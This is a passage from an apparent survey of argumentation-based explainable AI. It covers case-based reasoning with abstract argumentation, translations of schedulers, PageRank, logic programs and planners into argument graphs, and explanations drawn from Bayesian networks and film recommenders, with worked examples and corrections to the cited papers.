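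The general argument for such models comes from outside argumentation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes, models whose workings people cannot follow. Trying to explain black boxes, Rudin argues, is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could do catastrophic harm in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice. An explanation added to a black box afterwards is wrong wherever it disagrees with the model, and readers cannot tell which cases those are. If it never disagreed, it could make the decisions itself and nobody would need the black box.

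This argument supports any interpretable model, including a short decision tree, so supporters of argumentation need a further reason. They usually say that argumentation lets users dispute a model's reasoning. According to *Preference-Based Abstract Argumentation for Case-Based Reasoning (with Appendix)* (Gould, Paulino-Passos and colleagues, 2024), clinicians have to understand a decision-support tool before they can trust it or resolve disagreements with it. With a graph of arguments, a clinician who disagrees can reject a specific argument or add a counterargument, and the program then recomputes the result.

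### A film recommender that weighs objections

*Argument-based mixed recommenders and their application to movie suggestion* (Briguez, Budán and colleagues, 2014) describes a recommender built in defeasible logic programming (DeLP). It has four pairs of rules, each with one rule for recommending a film and one against. The pairs cover the film's average rating, its genres, its actors, and its genres and actors together. An average rating above 3.8 stars, the mean for the whole dataset, is a reason to recommend a film, and a lower one is a reason not to. A user's favourite genres are the three that occur most often among the films the user gave four stars or more.

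When two arguments conflict, the program first compares them using a ranking of the rules. If the ranking does not decide between them, the program selects the argument based on more specific information. It then builds a dialectical tree, with the argument under test at the root and each argument's defeaters below it, and works upwards from the leaves. An argument stands if it has no defeaters or if all its defeaters fall; otherwise it falls. If no argument for recommending or rejecting the film stands, the answer is "undecided".

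The paper's main example is whether to recommend the film *Hulk* to a user called Ana. Jennifer Connelly, one of Ana's favourite actors, has a leading role, and Ana likes action films. The designers ranked favourite actors and genres above ratings, so the argument from Connelly and the genre outranks the argument against, and the system recommends *Hulk*. The survey by Čyras and colleagues uses the same film and user to illustrate the opposite outcome, where an undefeated argument against recommending *Hulk* attacks the argument for it and blocks the recommendation. Both examples use the same procedure, and the result depends on the facts about Ana and the film and on the designers' ranking.

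Producing the explanation takes little extra work because the program has a sentence template for each rule and fills in the names from the winning argument. Ana reads that the film has one of her favourite actors in a lead role and belongs to one of her favourite genres. This accurately reports the winning argument but omits the losing one, so Ana does not learn that the system found anything against the film. The guarantee against misreporting applies only to the whole tree, because a summary can mislead by omission.

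People had to write this recommender's knowledge by hand, which is an obvious drawback. Briguez and colleagues regard it partly as an advantage, since anyone can add an exception without changing the other rules. If feedback showed that viewers in South America tended to dislike Hollywood dramas even when drama was their favourite genre, one extra rule would cover it. But hand-written rules can also leave many questions unanswered. The pair of rules that combines actors and genres left 2,849 of 3,000 test questions undecided when used alone. All four pairs together left none undecided, because the rating rules always produced an answer. Briguez and colleagues also chose the ranking themselves, after seeing how precise each pair was in their tests.

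### Past cases as arguments

Abstract argumentation for case-based reasoning, or AA-CBR, takes its arguments from data. Each past case becomes an argument for deciding similar cases in the same way. In the version that Čyras, Satoh and Toni (2016) describe in *Explanation for Case-Based Reasoning via Abstract Argumentation*, a case is a set of features with one of two outcomes, plus or minus. The designers choose one outcome as the default, which the program predicts unless the past cases give it a reason not to. The method then has four parts:

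- The default case has no features and carries the default outcome.
- A past case attacks another past case, or the default case, if the two have different outcomes, the attacker has all the other's features and at least one more, and no third case with the attacker's outcome lies strictly between them.
- The new case attacks every past case that has a feature the new case lacks, because such a case is irrelevant to it.
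- The program computes the grounded extension. If the default case is in it, the prediction is the default outcome, and otherwise it is the opposite.

In symbols, where X and Y are sets of features and x and y are outcomes:

(X, x) attacks (Y, y) if x ≠ y, X ⊃ Y, and there is no case (Z, x) with X ⊃ Z ⊃ Y

*Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation (with Appendix)* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2021) illustrates this with an example from criminal law. The default outcome is "not guilty" (−), which represents the presumption of innocence. Feature A is that the defendant committed homicide, and feature B is that it was in self-defence. A court has convicted one defendant with A alone and acquitted another with both A and B. The casebase is therefore ({A}, +) and ({A, B}, −), together with the default case (∅, −). The conviction attacks the default case,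 and the acquittal attacks the conviction.

Suppose one new defendant has only feature A, and another has A, B and a new feature C, for example that the killing happened at night.

| New case | Past cases it attacks | Grounded extension | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | ({A, B}, −) | new case, ({A}, +) | + (guilty) |
| {A, B, C} | none | new case, ({A, B}, −), default case | − (not guilty) |

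The dispute trees have no branches here, so each fits on a line, with every arrow running from an attacker to its target:

{A}: (∅, −) ← ({A}, +) ← ({A, B}, −) ← new case
{A, B, C}: (∅, −) ← ({A}, +) ← ({A, B}, −)

The tree for {A} starts from the presumption of innocence. The opponent cites the earlier conviction for homicide, and the proponent replies with the acquittal for self-defence. The opponent then points out that the new defendant did not act in self-defence, which makes the acquittal irrelevant. The proponent cannot reply, so the presumption is defeated. In the tree for {A, B, C}, the acquittal applies and the opponent cannot answer it, so the presumption survives. This tree has the same shape as the chain from c through b to a in the lasagna example. Feature C does not appear in it because no past case has that feature.

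The condition about a third case can change the verdict. Suppose a court also convicts someone of a homicide at night, ({A, C}, +), a result the casebase already implied. Without the condition, this conviction would directly attack the default case, the presumption of innocence. The self-defence acquittal could not attack the conviction in turn, because the acquittal lacks feature C, so the program would find the defendant with features A, B and C guilty. With the condition, the night-time conviction attacks nothing, because the plain homicide conviction lies between it and the default case, and the prediction stays "not guilty".

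As long as no two past cases have identical features and different outcomes, every attack among them runs from a larger set of features to a smaller one, so the graph has no cycles. The grounded semantics therefore leaves no argument undecided, and the standard alternatives, such as stable extensions, give the same answer, so the choice between them needs no defence. A past case is nearest to the new one if the new case has all its features and no other relevant past case contains those features and more. If all the nearest cases have the same outcome, the program is guaranteed to predict that outcome.

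### When a new precedent changes the law

AA-CBR is nonmonotonic, as a system of precedent should be, so adding a case can remove an earlier conclusion. Before the self-defence acquittal was added, the casebase led to a conviction for anyone with feature A, including people who had killed in self-defence. With the acquittal added, it no longer does so for self-defence cases.

Paulino-Passos and Toni show that adding one of AA-CBR's own predictions to its data can also change its other predictions, so the method is not cautiously monotonic. Their counterexample adds two defamation cases to the casebase: a conviction, and an acquittal because the damaging allegation was true. Two new defendants, Smith and Jones, both killed in self-defence and both committed defamation, but only Jones's allegation was true. AA-CBR predicts that Smith is guilty, because he has no answer to the defamation charge,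 and that Jones is not guilty. But if a court first convicts Smith, as predicted, and his case joins the casebase, AA-CBR predicts that Jones is guilty.

Smith's case has all the features of the self-defence acquittal and one more, so it attacks that acquittal. Once the acquittal is defeated, the plain homicide conviction stands and defeats the presumption of innocence. The casebase does not record that Smith's conviction was for defamation, so the program treats the conviction as an exception to self-defence. Jones's dispute tree represents this reasoning faithfully, and it would also help a lawyer find the fault, since it shows the program using Smith's conviction to set aside a plea of self-defence.

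The same thing can happen with real precedents. Paulino-Passos and Toni used 32 American trade secret cases and constructed a dispute that the program decides for the plaintiff. When they added one factor favouring the defendant, the program decided for the defendant. But if the original dispute is decided first and added to the casebase, the plaintiff wins the modified one too, so a lawyer could win it just by having it heard later.

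To fix this, Paulino-Passos and Toni propose a revised version, cAA-CBR, which works through the past cases from the least specific to the most specific and adds a case only if the graph built so far predicts the wrong outcome for it. The graph already predicts Smith's conviction, so the program leaves that case out, and Jones remains not guilty. They prove that this version is cautiously monotonic.

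The revised method also handles noise, meaning past cases with identical features but different outcomes. Suppose courts have convicted one defendant with feature A and acquitted another. In the original method, these two cases attack each other, so the grounded semantics leaves both cases and the default case undecided. Because the default case is not in the extension, the program predicts "guilty", although it has accepted no argument for guilt. The revised method keeps the conviction, which contradicts the default, and drops the acquittal. The prediction is still "guilty", but it now rests on an accepted case that a reader can inspect. This explains the verdict better but provides no better evidence for it. A casebase is a set, so ninety-nine acquittals with identical features count as one, and a single conviction would still prevail over them.

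### Explaining decisions that people made

*Explanations by arbitrated argumentative dispute* (Čyras, Birch et al., 2019) applies the method to bills in the UK Parliament. Hundreds of bills are introduced each year, too many for legal experts to explain individually why each did or did not pass. The method represents each bill as a case, with features such as its type, number of sponsors and place in the ballot, and the stages it has reached. Two fictitious disputants cite earlier bills for and against the outcome, and the bill in question serves as the arbiter, ruling out those that do not apply. The method also identifies "excess features", which helped the winning side.

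Stages are a proxy for unrecorded information. If two bills have the same features but the one that got further had a different outcome, something relevant may have changed along the way, so the more advanced bill attacks the other. However, Gould and colleagues constructed a small casebase in which a new case exactly matches a past case in features and stages, yet the program predicts the opposite outcome. An irrelevant case stops the matching one from attacking the default, so the guarantee about nearest cases fails once stages are added.

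The 2021 survey lists this system as intrinsic, which is correct for the program's own reasoning. But Parliament decided the outcome of each bill without computing a grounded extension. As an explanation of why a bill failed, the dispute tree is therefore a hypothesis about Parliament's decisions and is not guaranteed to be faithful to them. It also cannot account for what the bill proposed, because none of the features describes a bill's content.

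### Who decides which cases count for more

So far, one case has overridden another by having more features. Gould and colleagues give an example where this ordering can go wrong. A program assesses patients' health, with "poor" as the cautious default. One past patient exercised, ate well and was in good health. Another had an infection and was in poor health. A new patient exercises and eats well but has an infection. The program predicts good health, because the infection case does not include exercise and diet and so cannot attack the case that does. A clinician might reasonably object that an infection matters more than exercise.

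The obvious repair is to give infection and sleep high priority, and to rank any case with more high-priority features above any case with fewer. The infection case then attacks the exercise-and-diet case, and the prediction becomes "poor". But the program now also predicts poor health for a patient who exercises and sleeps well, although both features occur only in healthy patients. The exercise-and-diet case now lies between the sleep case and the default, so the sleep case can no longer attack the default. The exercise-and-diet case cannot attack the default effectively either, because this patient has no record of a healthy diet and the new case rules the exercise-and-diet case out as irrelevant.

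Gould and colleagues therefore let users supply several orderings and rank them. The program compares cases by the most important ordering and moves to the next only to break ties. One case can block another's attack only if it is no larger on any of the orderings. This method gives the answer the clinician wanted for both patients and strengthens the guarantee about nearest cases. If several nearest cases disagree, the program follows the ones closest to the new case on the most important ordering, provided those agree with each other.

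Gould and colleagues tested this version on data from people with a primary brain tumour, predicting whether the disease would progress. The data came from wrist-worn activity monitors and questionnaires, and they ranked activity above the questionnaire answers. Changing only how the program compared cases moved its accuracy between 0.60 and 0.78, so the ordering is a substantial part of the model. The dispute tree does not show this ordering, so a reader who sees the infection case defeat the exercise-and-diet case could mistake a clinician's ranking for a lesson from past patients. Readers therefore need to see the tree and the ordering together. Gould and colleagues leave learning the ranking from data to future work.

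The choice of features matters just as much. Suppose the records show that the killing in the self-defence acquittal happened on a Tuesday. A new defendant who killed in self-defence on a Wednesday lacks that feature, so the program discards the acquittal as irrelevant and predicts "guilty". AA-CBR cannot give Tuesday less weight than self-defence, a limitation that de Olim Gaul, Gould and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Object-Centric Case-Based Reasoning via Argumentation*. A person or another program has to remove unhelpful features beforehand. The method also cannot take images directly, so de Olim Gaul and colleagues use a neural network to extract the features, and the argumentation explains only what happens after that. AA-CBR replaces hand-written rules with past cases, but people still choose the features, the default outcome and the ordering.

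### Faithful graphs that nobody can read

Every past case is an argument, so the graph grows with the data. It grows quickly in the trade-secrets study, where each factor favours one side. A plaintiff who won despite certain factors for the defendant should also win without them, so Paulino-Passos and Toni turn each case into many, one for every subset of the factors that favoured the losing side. A case that the plaintiff won despite five such factors becomes 2⁵ = 32 arguments. They do not claim that this method scales. For the parliamentary bills, Čyras, Birch and colleagues turned to large-scale visualisations.

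A dispute tree is smaller than the whole graph, but it still branches wherever many past cases support the opposite outcome. Paulino-Passos and Toni prove that deleting past cases from which no chain of attacks leads to the default case never changes a prediction. Other methods of shrinking the graph lack this guarantee. De Olim Gaul and colleagues, for example, group similar cases and keep representatives. The explanations are still faithful because the smaller casebase is now the model, but this casebase may decide some cases differently from the original.

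## The case for complete post-hoc explanation: exact translation into arguments

AA-CBR's explanations are faithful because the graph produces the decision, so anyone who wants them has to use AA-CBR. Many people already have a model that works well and contains no arguments, such as the software that draws up a hospital's rota. Supporters of complete post-hoc explanation would keep that model, prove that an argumentation framework represents it exactly, and take the explanations from the framework.

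The proof has to establish two properties. In the earlier loan example, where argument a stands for "refuse this loan", they are:

- Soundness: if the framework accepts a, the lender's system refuses the loan. This rules out explanations of decisions that the system never made.
- Completeness: if the lender's system refuses the loan, the framework accepts a. This rules out refusals that the framework cannot explain.

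Despite its name, a complete post-hoc explanation must be sound as well as complete. Either property is easy to get alone, since a framework that accepts nothing is trivially sound and one that accepts everything is trivially complete.

Rudin objected that an explanation that always agreed with a black box would make the black box unnecessary. One reply is that checking an answer is often far easier than finding one, so an argumentation framework can be fast enough to explain a model's answers even if it is much too slow to replace the model.

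### Schedules as sets of arguments

*Argumentation for Explainable Scheduling (Full Paper with Proofs)* (Čyras, Letsios and colleagues, 2018) places a layer of argumentation between an optimisation solver and its user. The solver divides jobs among identical machines so that the last machine finishes as early as possible. The machines could be, for example, nurses who share tasks and all want to go home early. The user can ask about the solver's schedule or propose a different one.

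Suppose jobs A, B and C take 4, 3 and 2 hours. A user proposes giving A and B to machine 1 and C to machine 2, so machine 1 finishes after 7 hours and machine 2 after 2. Each possible pairing of a machine with a job becomes an argument, which makes six arguments. For example, argument 1A stands for "machine 1 does job A".

In the feasibility framework, arguments that assign the same job to different machines attack each other, so 1A and 2A attack each other, as do 1B and 2B, and 1C and 2C. A stable extension must contain exactly one argument from each pair, because including both would create an internal conflict and including neither would leave both unattacked. The graph therefore has eight stable extensions, one for each way of assigning the three jobs to the two machines. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker, so it would be useless here.

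The optimality framework starts from the same graph and adjusts it to the proposed schedule. The program looks at the machine that finishes last and tests every move of one of its jobs to another machine, and every swap of one of its jobs for a shorter one elsewhere. Write C for a machine's finishing time and p for a job's length:

moving job j helps if C(last) > C(other) + p(j)
swapping j for a shorter job k helps if C(last) + p(k) > C(other) + p(j)

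For each helpful move, the program deletes the attack from the current assignment to the better one. For each helpful swap, it adds an attack from the shorter job's assignment to the longer job's. The proposed schedule corresponds to the set {1A, 1B, 2C}, and all four possible changes would help:

| Change to the graph | Why the set is no longer stable | Advice | New finishing time |
|---|---|---|---|
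| Delete attack from 1A to 2A | It does not attack 2A | Move A to machine 2 | 6 |
| Delete attack from 1B to 2B | It does not attack 2B | Move B to machine 2 | 5 |
| Add attack from 2C to 1A | 2C and 1A conflict | Swap A and C | 5 |
| Add attack from 2C to 1B | 2C and 1B conflict | Swap B and C | 6 |

A sentence template turns each row into an explanation, for example that the schedule is not efficient because swapping jobs B and C would improve it. Each explanation involves at most two assignments and one attack or missing attack, so the user need not follow a chain of arguments. However, the graph does not rank the advice. A user who swaps B and C gets a finishing time of 6, and needs a new graph to learn that moving C as well would reduce it to 5. With 9 hours of work and two machines, no schedule of these jobs can finish earlier than that.

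Users can also fix decisions. If machine 2 cannot do job B, the program makes 2B attack itself, so no conflict-free set can contain it. If machine 1 must do job A, the program removes every attack on 1A, so every stable extension includes it. This third framework does not account for efficiency. Because the optimality framework does not account for fixed decisions, the program would still suggest moving B to machine 2 after the user had forbidden it, and only a separate check would reveal the problem.

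### What the scheduling theorem guarantees

Čyras and colleagues prove that a schedule is infeasible, inefficient or contrary to a fixed decision exactly when the presence or absence of an attack in the relevant framework explains why. In this theorem, "efficient" means only that no single move or swap passes the tests above.

An efficient schedule may not be the best one. Suppose machine 1 has two 3-hour jobs and machine 2 has four 1-hour jobs, so machine 1 finishes after 6 hours. Moving a 3-hour job to machine 2 would make that machine finish after 7 hours, and swapping a 3-hour job for a 1-hour job would make it finish after 6. Neither change shortens the schedule, so the set is stable and the schedule counts as efficient in the framework. But exchanging one 3-hour job for two 1-hour jobs would let both machines finish after 5 hours.

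The reverse error is also possible. Čyras and colleagues state that every optimal schedule passes both tests, but their proof overlooks ties. Suppose machine 1 has one 4-hour job, machine 2 has two 2-hour jobs and machine 3 has none. No schedule can finish sooner, because one job takes 4 hours. Yet this schedule fails one of the tests, because machine 2's 4 hours exceed the 0 + 2 hours machine 3 would have after taking a 2-hour job. The framework classifies the schedule as inefficient, and the template produces a false explanation that the move would reduce the longest finishing time. The theorem still holds, because the framework matches the two tests exactly, but in this case the tests do not quite match what the user wants to know.

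Čyras and colleagues use local tests because finding the best schedule is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no program could explain in polynomial time whether an arbitrary schedule is optimal. With n jobs and m machines, their method explains what is wrong with a schedule in O(n²m²) time. For 100 jobs and 10 machines, the graph has 1,000 arguments and the bound is on the order of a million steps, whereas there are 10¹⁰⁰ ways to assign the jobs to machines. This answers Rudin's objection for scheduling, because the optimality framework can check a schedule quickly but someone has to supply the schedule first.

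*Argumentation for Explainable Workforce Optimisation (with Appendix)* (Leigh, Letsios and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a harder problem at Terranova, a company that makes software for utilities. Workers travel between jobs that require particular skills and instruments, and an instrument such as a van may require a skill of its own. The order of the jobs affects how far workers travel, so an additional framework checks each worker's route. Suppose a worker starts and ends at (0, 0), with two jobs at (5, 12) and one at (3, 4). The round trip is about 42.5 if the worker does the nearer job between the other two, and about 26.2 if the worker does it first. In the graph for the longer route, the argument for the nearer job attacks itself, so the user can see that this job should move. Building all the frameworks takes O(mn(mn + K + t)) time for K skills and t instruments, so the extra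 requirements add little computation.

However, this version covers less of the problem, because Leigh and colleagues do not use argumentation to check that each job has exactly one place in the sequence. When Terranova employees tried the tool, one question sent it into a loop. A job needed two instruments that different workers held, so moving the job from one worker to the other never solved the problem. The right answer was to move an instrument first. Separate frameworks check jobs and instruments, so advice that satisfies one can fail to satisfy the other.

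### PageRank as a contest between links

The scheduling frameworks test a finished schedule and do not show how the solver found it. A translation of PageRank goes further and reproduces the model's own arithmetic. PageRank scores web pages by imagining a surfer who follows a random link from the current page with probability d, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. With N pages, the score of page u is:

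R(u) = (1 − d) / N + d × (sum of R(v) / number of links on v, over all pages v that link to u)

In an example with three pages, X links to Y and Z, Y links to Z, and Z links to X. Their scores are 0.3878 for X, 0.2148 for Y and 0.3974 for Z.

The obvious translation makes each page an argument and each link a support. Albini, Baroni and colleagues, in *PageRank as an Argumentation Semantics*, show that this can mislead. Page Z has two supporters, X and Y. X contributes about 0.165 to Z's score and Y about 0.183, because X divides its influence between two links while Y has only one. A reader would assume that X contributes more, since it is much stronger than Y. For the same reason, the translation violates monotonicity, because two pages with equally strong supporters can have different strengths.

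Albini and colleagues therefore turn the links into arguments too. A page supports each of its outgoing links, and each link supports the page it leads to. Links from the same page attack one another, because they compete for that page's strength. Pages have a base score of (1 − d) / N, here 0.05, and links have a base score of 0. The semantics is:

strength = base score + √d × (sum of supporters' strengths) / (number of attackers + 1)

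In the example, √d is about 0.922, and the link from X to Z has one attacker, the link from X to Y:

X to Z: 0.922 × 0.3878 / 2 = 0.1788
Y to Z: 0.922 × 0.2148 / 1 = 0.1980
Z: 0.05 + 0.922 × (0.1788 + 0.1980) = 0.3974

The graph now shows that Y's link contributes more, and Z's strength equals its PageRank score. Albini and colleagues prove that this equality holds for every page in any such graph. Influence is multiplied by √d from a page to a link and by √d again from the link to the next page, for a total factor of d. The number of attackers plus one is the number of links on the original page.

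A reader can also use the graph to predict the effect of some changes. If X removes its link to Y, the link from X to Z loses its only attacker, so Z's score should rise. Recalculating confirms this, with Z rising to 0.486. The size of the increase is hard to predict because the pages link in a circle and every score changes.

Albini and colleagues designed this semantics to reproduce PageRank. Unusually, it counts an argument's attackers but ignores their strength. This causes no problem here, since links from the same page always have equal strength. But someone used to DF-QuAD would expect a weak attacker to weaken its target less than a strong one does, so the explanation has to include the formula as well as the graph.

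### Why a conclusion belongs to an answer set

Logic programs are closer to argumentation from the start. They consist of if-then rules, some of which contain conditions of the form "not p", meaning that the program has no proof of p. A solver looks for answer sets. A set of conclusions is an answer set if assuming that everything outside it is false and applying the rules yields exactly that set. The solver lists these conclusions without showing why any of them is included.

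Schulz and Toni (2014), in *Justifying Answer Sets using Argumentation*, translate such programs into assumption-based argumentation (ABA). The rules stay as they are, and each "not p" becomes an assumption whose contrary is p. They prove that a program's answer sets correspond one-to-one with the stable extensions of its translation. An earlier version of the method used ASPIC+ but did not need several of ASPIC+'s features, such as preferences and defeasible rules.

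In their main example, an eye doctor called Dr Smith plans laser surgery for Peter, a short-sighted student who likes sports and is afraid to touch his own eyes. The doctor's decision support program recommends an intraocular lens, one placed inside the eye. Three of its rules matter most here:

laser surgery ← short-sighted, not tight on money, not corrective lens
tight on money ← student, not rich parents
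corrective lens ← short-sighted, not laser surgery

The explanation is an attack tree, which is closely related to the dispute tree. Its root is the argument for laser surgery, which assumes that Peter is not tight on money. A second argument attacks the first by concluding that he is tight on money, since he is a student and nothing shows that his parents are rich. No argument attacks the second, so the tree ends and the program's answer excludes laser surgery.

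From this, the doctor can see which assumption to check. If Peter's parents turn out to be rich, the argument about money fails. The program then has two answer sets, one with laser surgery and one with the intraocular lens, so the doctor's plan is allowed but not required.

The same conclusion can have several attack trees, and some of them are circular. The argument for a corrective lens also attacks laser surgery, but it assumes that Peter will not have laser surgery. If the tree uses the corrective lens as its reply every time laser surgery comes up, it never ends. The grounded semantics excludes such defences, but stable extensions allow them. When a program has two answer sets, a circular tree can show that each is consistent with the rules, but not why the solver returned one rather than the other. The same is true of schedules when several are equally good.

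### Plans, decisions and contradictory databases

Planning also has an exact translation into ABA. *On Generating Explainable Plans with Assumption-based Argumentation* (Fan, 2018) turns every possible action at every step into an assumption. The contraries of each assumption are any other action at the same step and any precondition that does not hold. Fan proves that a plan exists exactly when the framework has a related admissible set for the goal, which leaves out irrelevant arguments. If a plan for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle puts the larger disc on the smaller one, the explanation for why the plan is invalid is that this move requires the disc on top to be smaller.

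The correspondence holds only for plans of a fixed length. Moving a tower of two discs takes three moves, so a framework for two-step plans would contain no solution, and a user could mistake this for proof that the puzzle is impossible.

In *Context-based and Explainable Decision Making with Argumentation*, Zeng, Fan and colleagues (2018) represent a decision problem as a graph that accounts for changing contexts, then reason about it in ABA. The best decisions correspond to admissible extensions, meaning conflict-free sets that defend all their members. One type of explanation gives the arguments behind a decision, and another gives the features of the context that led to it.

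The 2021 survey by Čyras and colleagues also describes a translation of queries in Datalog, a rule language for databases. In classical logic, a contradictory database entails every answer, so practical systems use special rules to answer queries despite the contradiction. Arioua and colleagues build arguments from the database's rules and show that the database entails an answer exactly when the framework accepts the corresponding argument. A defence tree, which resembles a dispute tree, then explains why the query succeeded or failed.

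### What an exact translation requires

All these proofs start from a formal specification of the model. Schedulers, logic programs and PageRank have one. A trained classifier also has one if its parameters are available, so researchers have also translated neural networks and random forests exactly. But a customer who can see only a lender's decisions has no specification to translate, and a hospital has none if a manager draws up the rota by judgement.

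A specification can also differ from what people mean by it. The scheduling paper suggests handling a cancelled job by forbidding every machine to do it. But it also defines a feasible schedule as one that assigns every job to a machine, so this change would make every schedule infeasible. The framework would represent the specification perfectly and report that the problem had no solution. It would be sensible to delete the job and build a new graph instead, but no theorem about the translation would show that this is necessary.

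The number of arguments a translation produces depends heavily on the formalism. The scheduling graph stays small because each assignment is a single argument. In ABA, a program has to construct arguments by chaining rules, and the number of arguments can grow much faster. *Instantiations and Computational Aspects of Non-Flat Assumption-based Argumentation* (2024) shows that frameworks whose rules can derive assumptions need exponentially many arguments in general. The answer-set translation is outside this class, since no rule in a logic program concludes "not p". An argument whose conclusion is neither an assumption nor the contrary of one is only an intermediate step, so a program can omit it without changing which sets of assumptions the semantics accepts. Even after this and two other kinds of pruning, the number of arguments can be exponential.

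Schulz and Toni point out that a program explaining an answer set never has to compute the stable extensions, because it can read off which arguments they contain from the answer set already computed.

Even a translation that takes little compute can produce a graph too large to read. Albini and colleagues applied theirs to a Wikipedia dataset with 965,748 pages and 7,388,700 links. Since pages and links are both arguments, the exact framework has more than eight million arguments. To explain the score of the article "Celtic People", they show only that article and the pages that link to it directly. In the simple translation, "Scottish People" looks like the main contributor because its own score is high. When links are included as arguments, the reader can see that "Celtic Music" contributes most, because "Scottish People" spreads its influence over many links. *Interpreting and explaining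 pagerank through argumentation semantics* (Albini, Baroni and colleagues, 2021) further develops the use of this translation for explanation.

The other translations need a similar selection. The scheduler reports single attacks, and an attack tree shows only one attacker for each rejected argument. The planner uses the related admissible sets that Fan and Toni introduced in *On Computing Explanations in Argumentation*. Some selections have their own guarantees, such as the theorem that every inefficient schedule has at least one explanation. The picture of "Celtic People" has a weaker guarantee. Its link strengths are exact, but it traces the article's score back only one step, omitting the pages that give "Celtic Music" its own score.

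## The case for approximate post-hoc explanation: keeping only the arguments that matter

The explanation of a Wikipedia article's PageRank score used only a small part of the exact framework. Supporters of approximate post-hoc explanation also select, but from the start. They decide which parts of a model become arguments and what an attack or a support means, and leave out the rest. Čyras and colleagues call the result an incomplete mapping between the model and the framework.

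One reason to leave arguments out is that nobody can read a graph with an argument for every neuron in a large network, and most neurons do not represent anything people have a name for. Merging similar neurons also shrinks the graph but makes it somewhat less exact. Another reason is that an exact translation may need to give the arrows an unusual semantics that readers could misread, as with PageRank. An approximate one lets researchers choose relations that behave as readers expect.

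Rudin objected that a post-hoc explanation is wrong wherever it disagrees with the model. Supporters can reply that omitting a reason is different from giving a false one, but then they have to show that the reasons they keep are true of the model.

### Arguments from a Bayesian network

Courts sometimes use Bayesian networks to weigh forensic evidence, although lawyers and judges are usually more at home with arguments than with probabilities. Timmer, Meyer and colleagues (2016), in *A Two-phase Method for Extracting Explanatory Arguments from Bayesian Networks*, therefore turn the network's reasoning into arguments. Their example is a criminal case with five variables:

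- The suspect has a motive with probability 0.05.
- The suspect committed the crime with probability 0.5 given a motive, and 0.01 otherwise.
- A psychologist reports a motive with probability 0.6 if there is one, and 0.1 if there is not.
- The suspect has an identical twin with probability 0.01.
- The DNA certainly matches if the suspect is guilty or has a twin. Otherwise it matches with probability one in a million.

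Before any evidence, the probability of guilt is 0.0345. A DNA match raises it to 0.78. If the police then find a twin, the probability falls back to 0.0345, because the twin accounts for the match. The network has no arrow between the crime and the twin, so a reader who follows the arrows could easily miss the twin's effect on the probability of guilt.

The first phase builds a support graph for one question, here whether the suspect committed the crime. Starting from that variable, the program adds its parents in the network (motive), its children (DNA match) and the other parents of its children (twin). It then looks for support for each of these in the same way, and finds that the psychologist's report supports motive. Each node has a list of variables that its own support may not use. These lists prevent circular reasoning and stop the program from arguing that a twin makes a match likely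 and a match makes guilt likely, which would count the twin as evidence of guilt. The program instead links the twin directly to the crime.

The second phase adds the evidence. Suppose the psychologist reports a motive and the DNA matches. The program removes the twin, about whom there is no evidence, and works from the observations towards the question. At each node it builds an argument for each of the two possible outcomes, and the better supported one defeats the other. The surviving argument runs from the report to a motive, and from the motive and the DNA match to guilt. It contains all the relevant evidence, favourable or not, so Timmer and colleagues read it as "because or despite". For example, a suspect was at the scene because the DNA matches, despite a witness who says otherwise.

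"Better supported" can mean two different things:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | claim true) / P(evidence | claim false)
posterior odds = P(claim true | evidence) / P(claim false | evidence)

Choosing between the likelihood ratio and posterior odds can change which argument wins. If the psychologist's report is the only evidence, the likelihood ratio for guilt is about 4.1, so the argument for guilt wins. But the probability of guilt is only 0.13, so under posterior odds the argument for innocence wins. Timmer and colleagues warn that a high likelihood ratio means only that a claim has become more likely. A juror who saw the argument for guilt without this warning could wrongly conclude that guilt is likely.

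They also apply the method to a real dispute about a car crash. The passenger blamed the driver for speeding, and the driver said that the passenger, who was drunk, had pulled the handbrake. The network has eleven variables, six of them observed. Both measures support the conclusion that the driver was not speeding, but the likelihood-ratio argument includes the claim that the driver lost control, while the posterior-odds argument includes the opposite. The evidence favours "not speeding" by a factor of only 2.8, yet the posterior odds are about 280,000 to 1. Nearly all of that comes from the network's starting assumption that the chance of speeding was one in 100,000, which the argument omits even though it shows the evidence.

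Timmer and colleagues stress that the arguments cannot replace the network's own calculations. Their method of comparing strengths also requires variables with only two values. If the network has no loops, the support graph has exactly one node per variable, but in a densely connected network with n variables it could in theory have up to n × 2ⁿ nodes. Pruning removes nodes with no evidence behind them and nodes that an observation makes redundant, but it does not rank the remaining evidence by importance. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) takes up this problem, noting that there is no obvious way to find the relevant parts of a large network, and proposes scoring arguments and splitting complex ones into simpler ones. *A framework to explain Bayesian models* criticises earlier work, including the method of Timmer and colleagues, for studying the interactions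 between arguments only superficially.

### A recommender with three relations

The Bayesian method mixes reasons for and against in its final argument, but *Argumentation-Based Recommendations*, by Rago, Cocarascu and Toni, keeps them separate. Their film recommender predicts a user's rating on a scale from −1 to 1. The prediction is a weighted average of similar users' ratings of the film and the user's average ratings of its actors, its genres and its directors. If the user has not rated an actor, for example, the program estimates that rating from films in which the actor appears.

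Suppose all the weights are 1. Similar users contribute 0.25. The two actors have ratings of 1 and 0.125, the two genres −0.5 and −0.375, and the director 0.5. The averages for actors and genres are 0.5625 and −0.4375, so the prediction is:

(0.25 + 0.5625 − 0.4375 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.219

(The paper gets 0.209, because in two places it divides by 1.5 where its own formula requires 2.)

To explain the prediction, the program turns films, actors, genres and directors into arguments. An actor attacks the film if the actor's rating is negative, supports it if the rating is positive, and neutralises it if the rating is zero. The same rule applies to genres and directors. Films affect their own actors, genres and directors in a similar way.

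The neutralising relation is necessary because the model takes averages. If a film lists one actor, whom the user rates 1, the actors' average is 1. If it also lists three actors rated 0, the average falls to 0.25. These three lower the average but are not attackers, because on their own they would give an average of 0, not a negative one.

Rago and colleagues justify these labels with a property they call weak balance. If exactly one argument affects another, the affected argument's strength must be negative if the relation is an attack, positive if it is a support, and zero if it is a neutraliser. They state that their framework always satisfies this property, but their formula allows exceptions because no argument in the framework represents similar users' ratings of the film itself. Suppose a film has only one feature, an actor whom the user rates −0.2, and similar users' ratings of the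 film contribute 0.25. With equal weights, the prediction is (0.25 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.025. The film has one attacker and no supporters, yet its strength is positive. A user would see only a reason against a film that the program recommends. Adding an argument to represent similar users' ratings would fix this.

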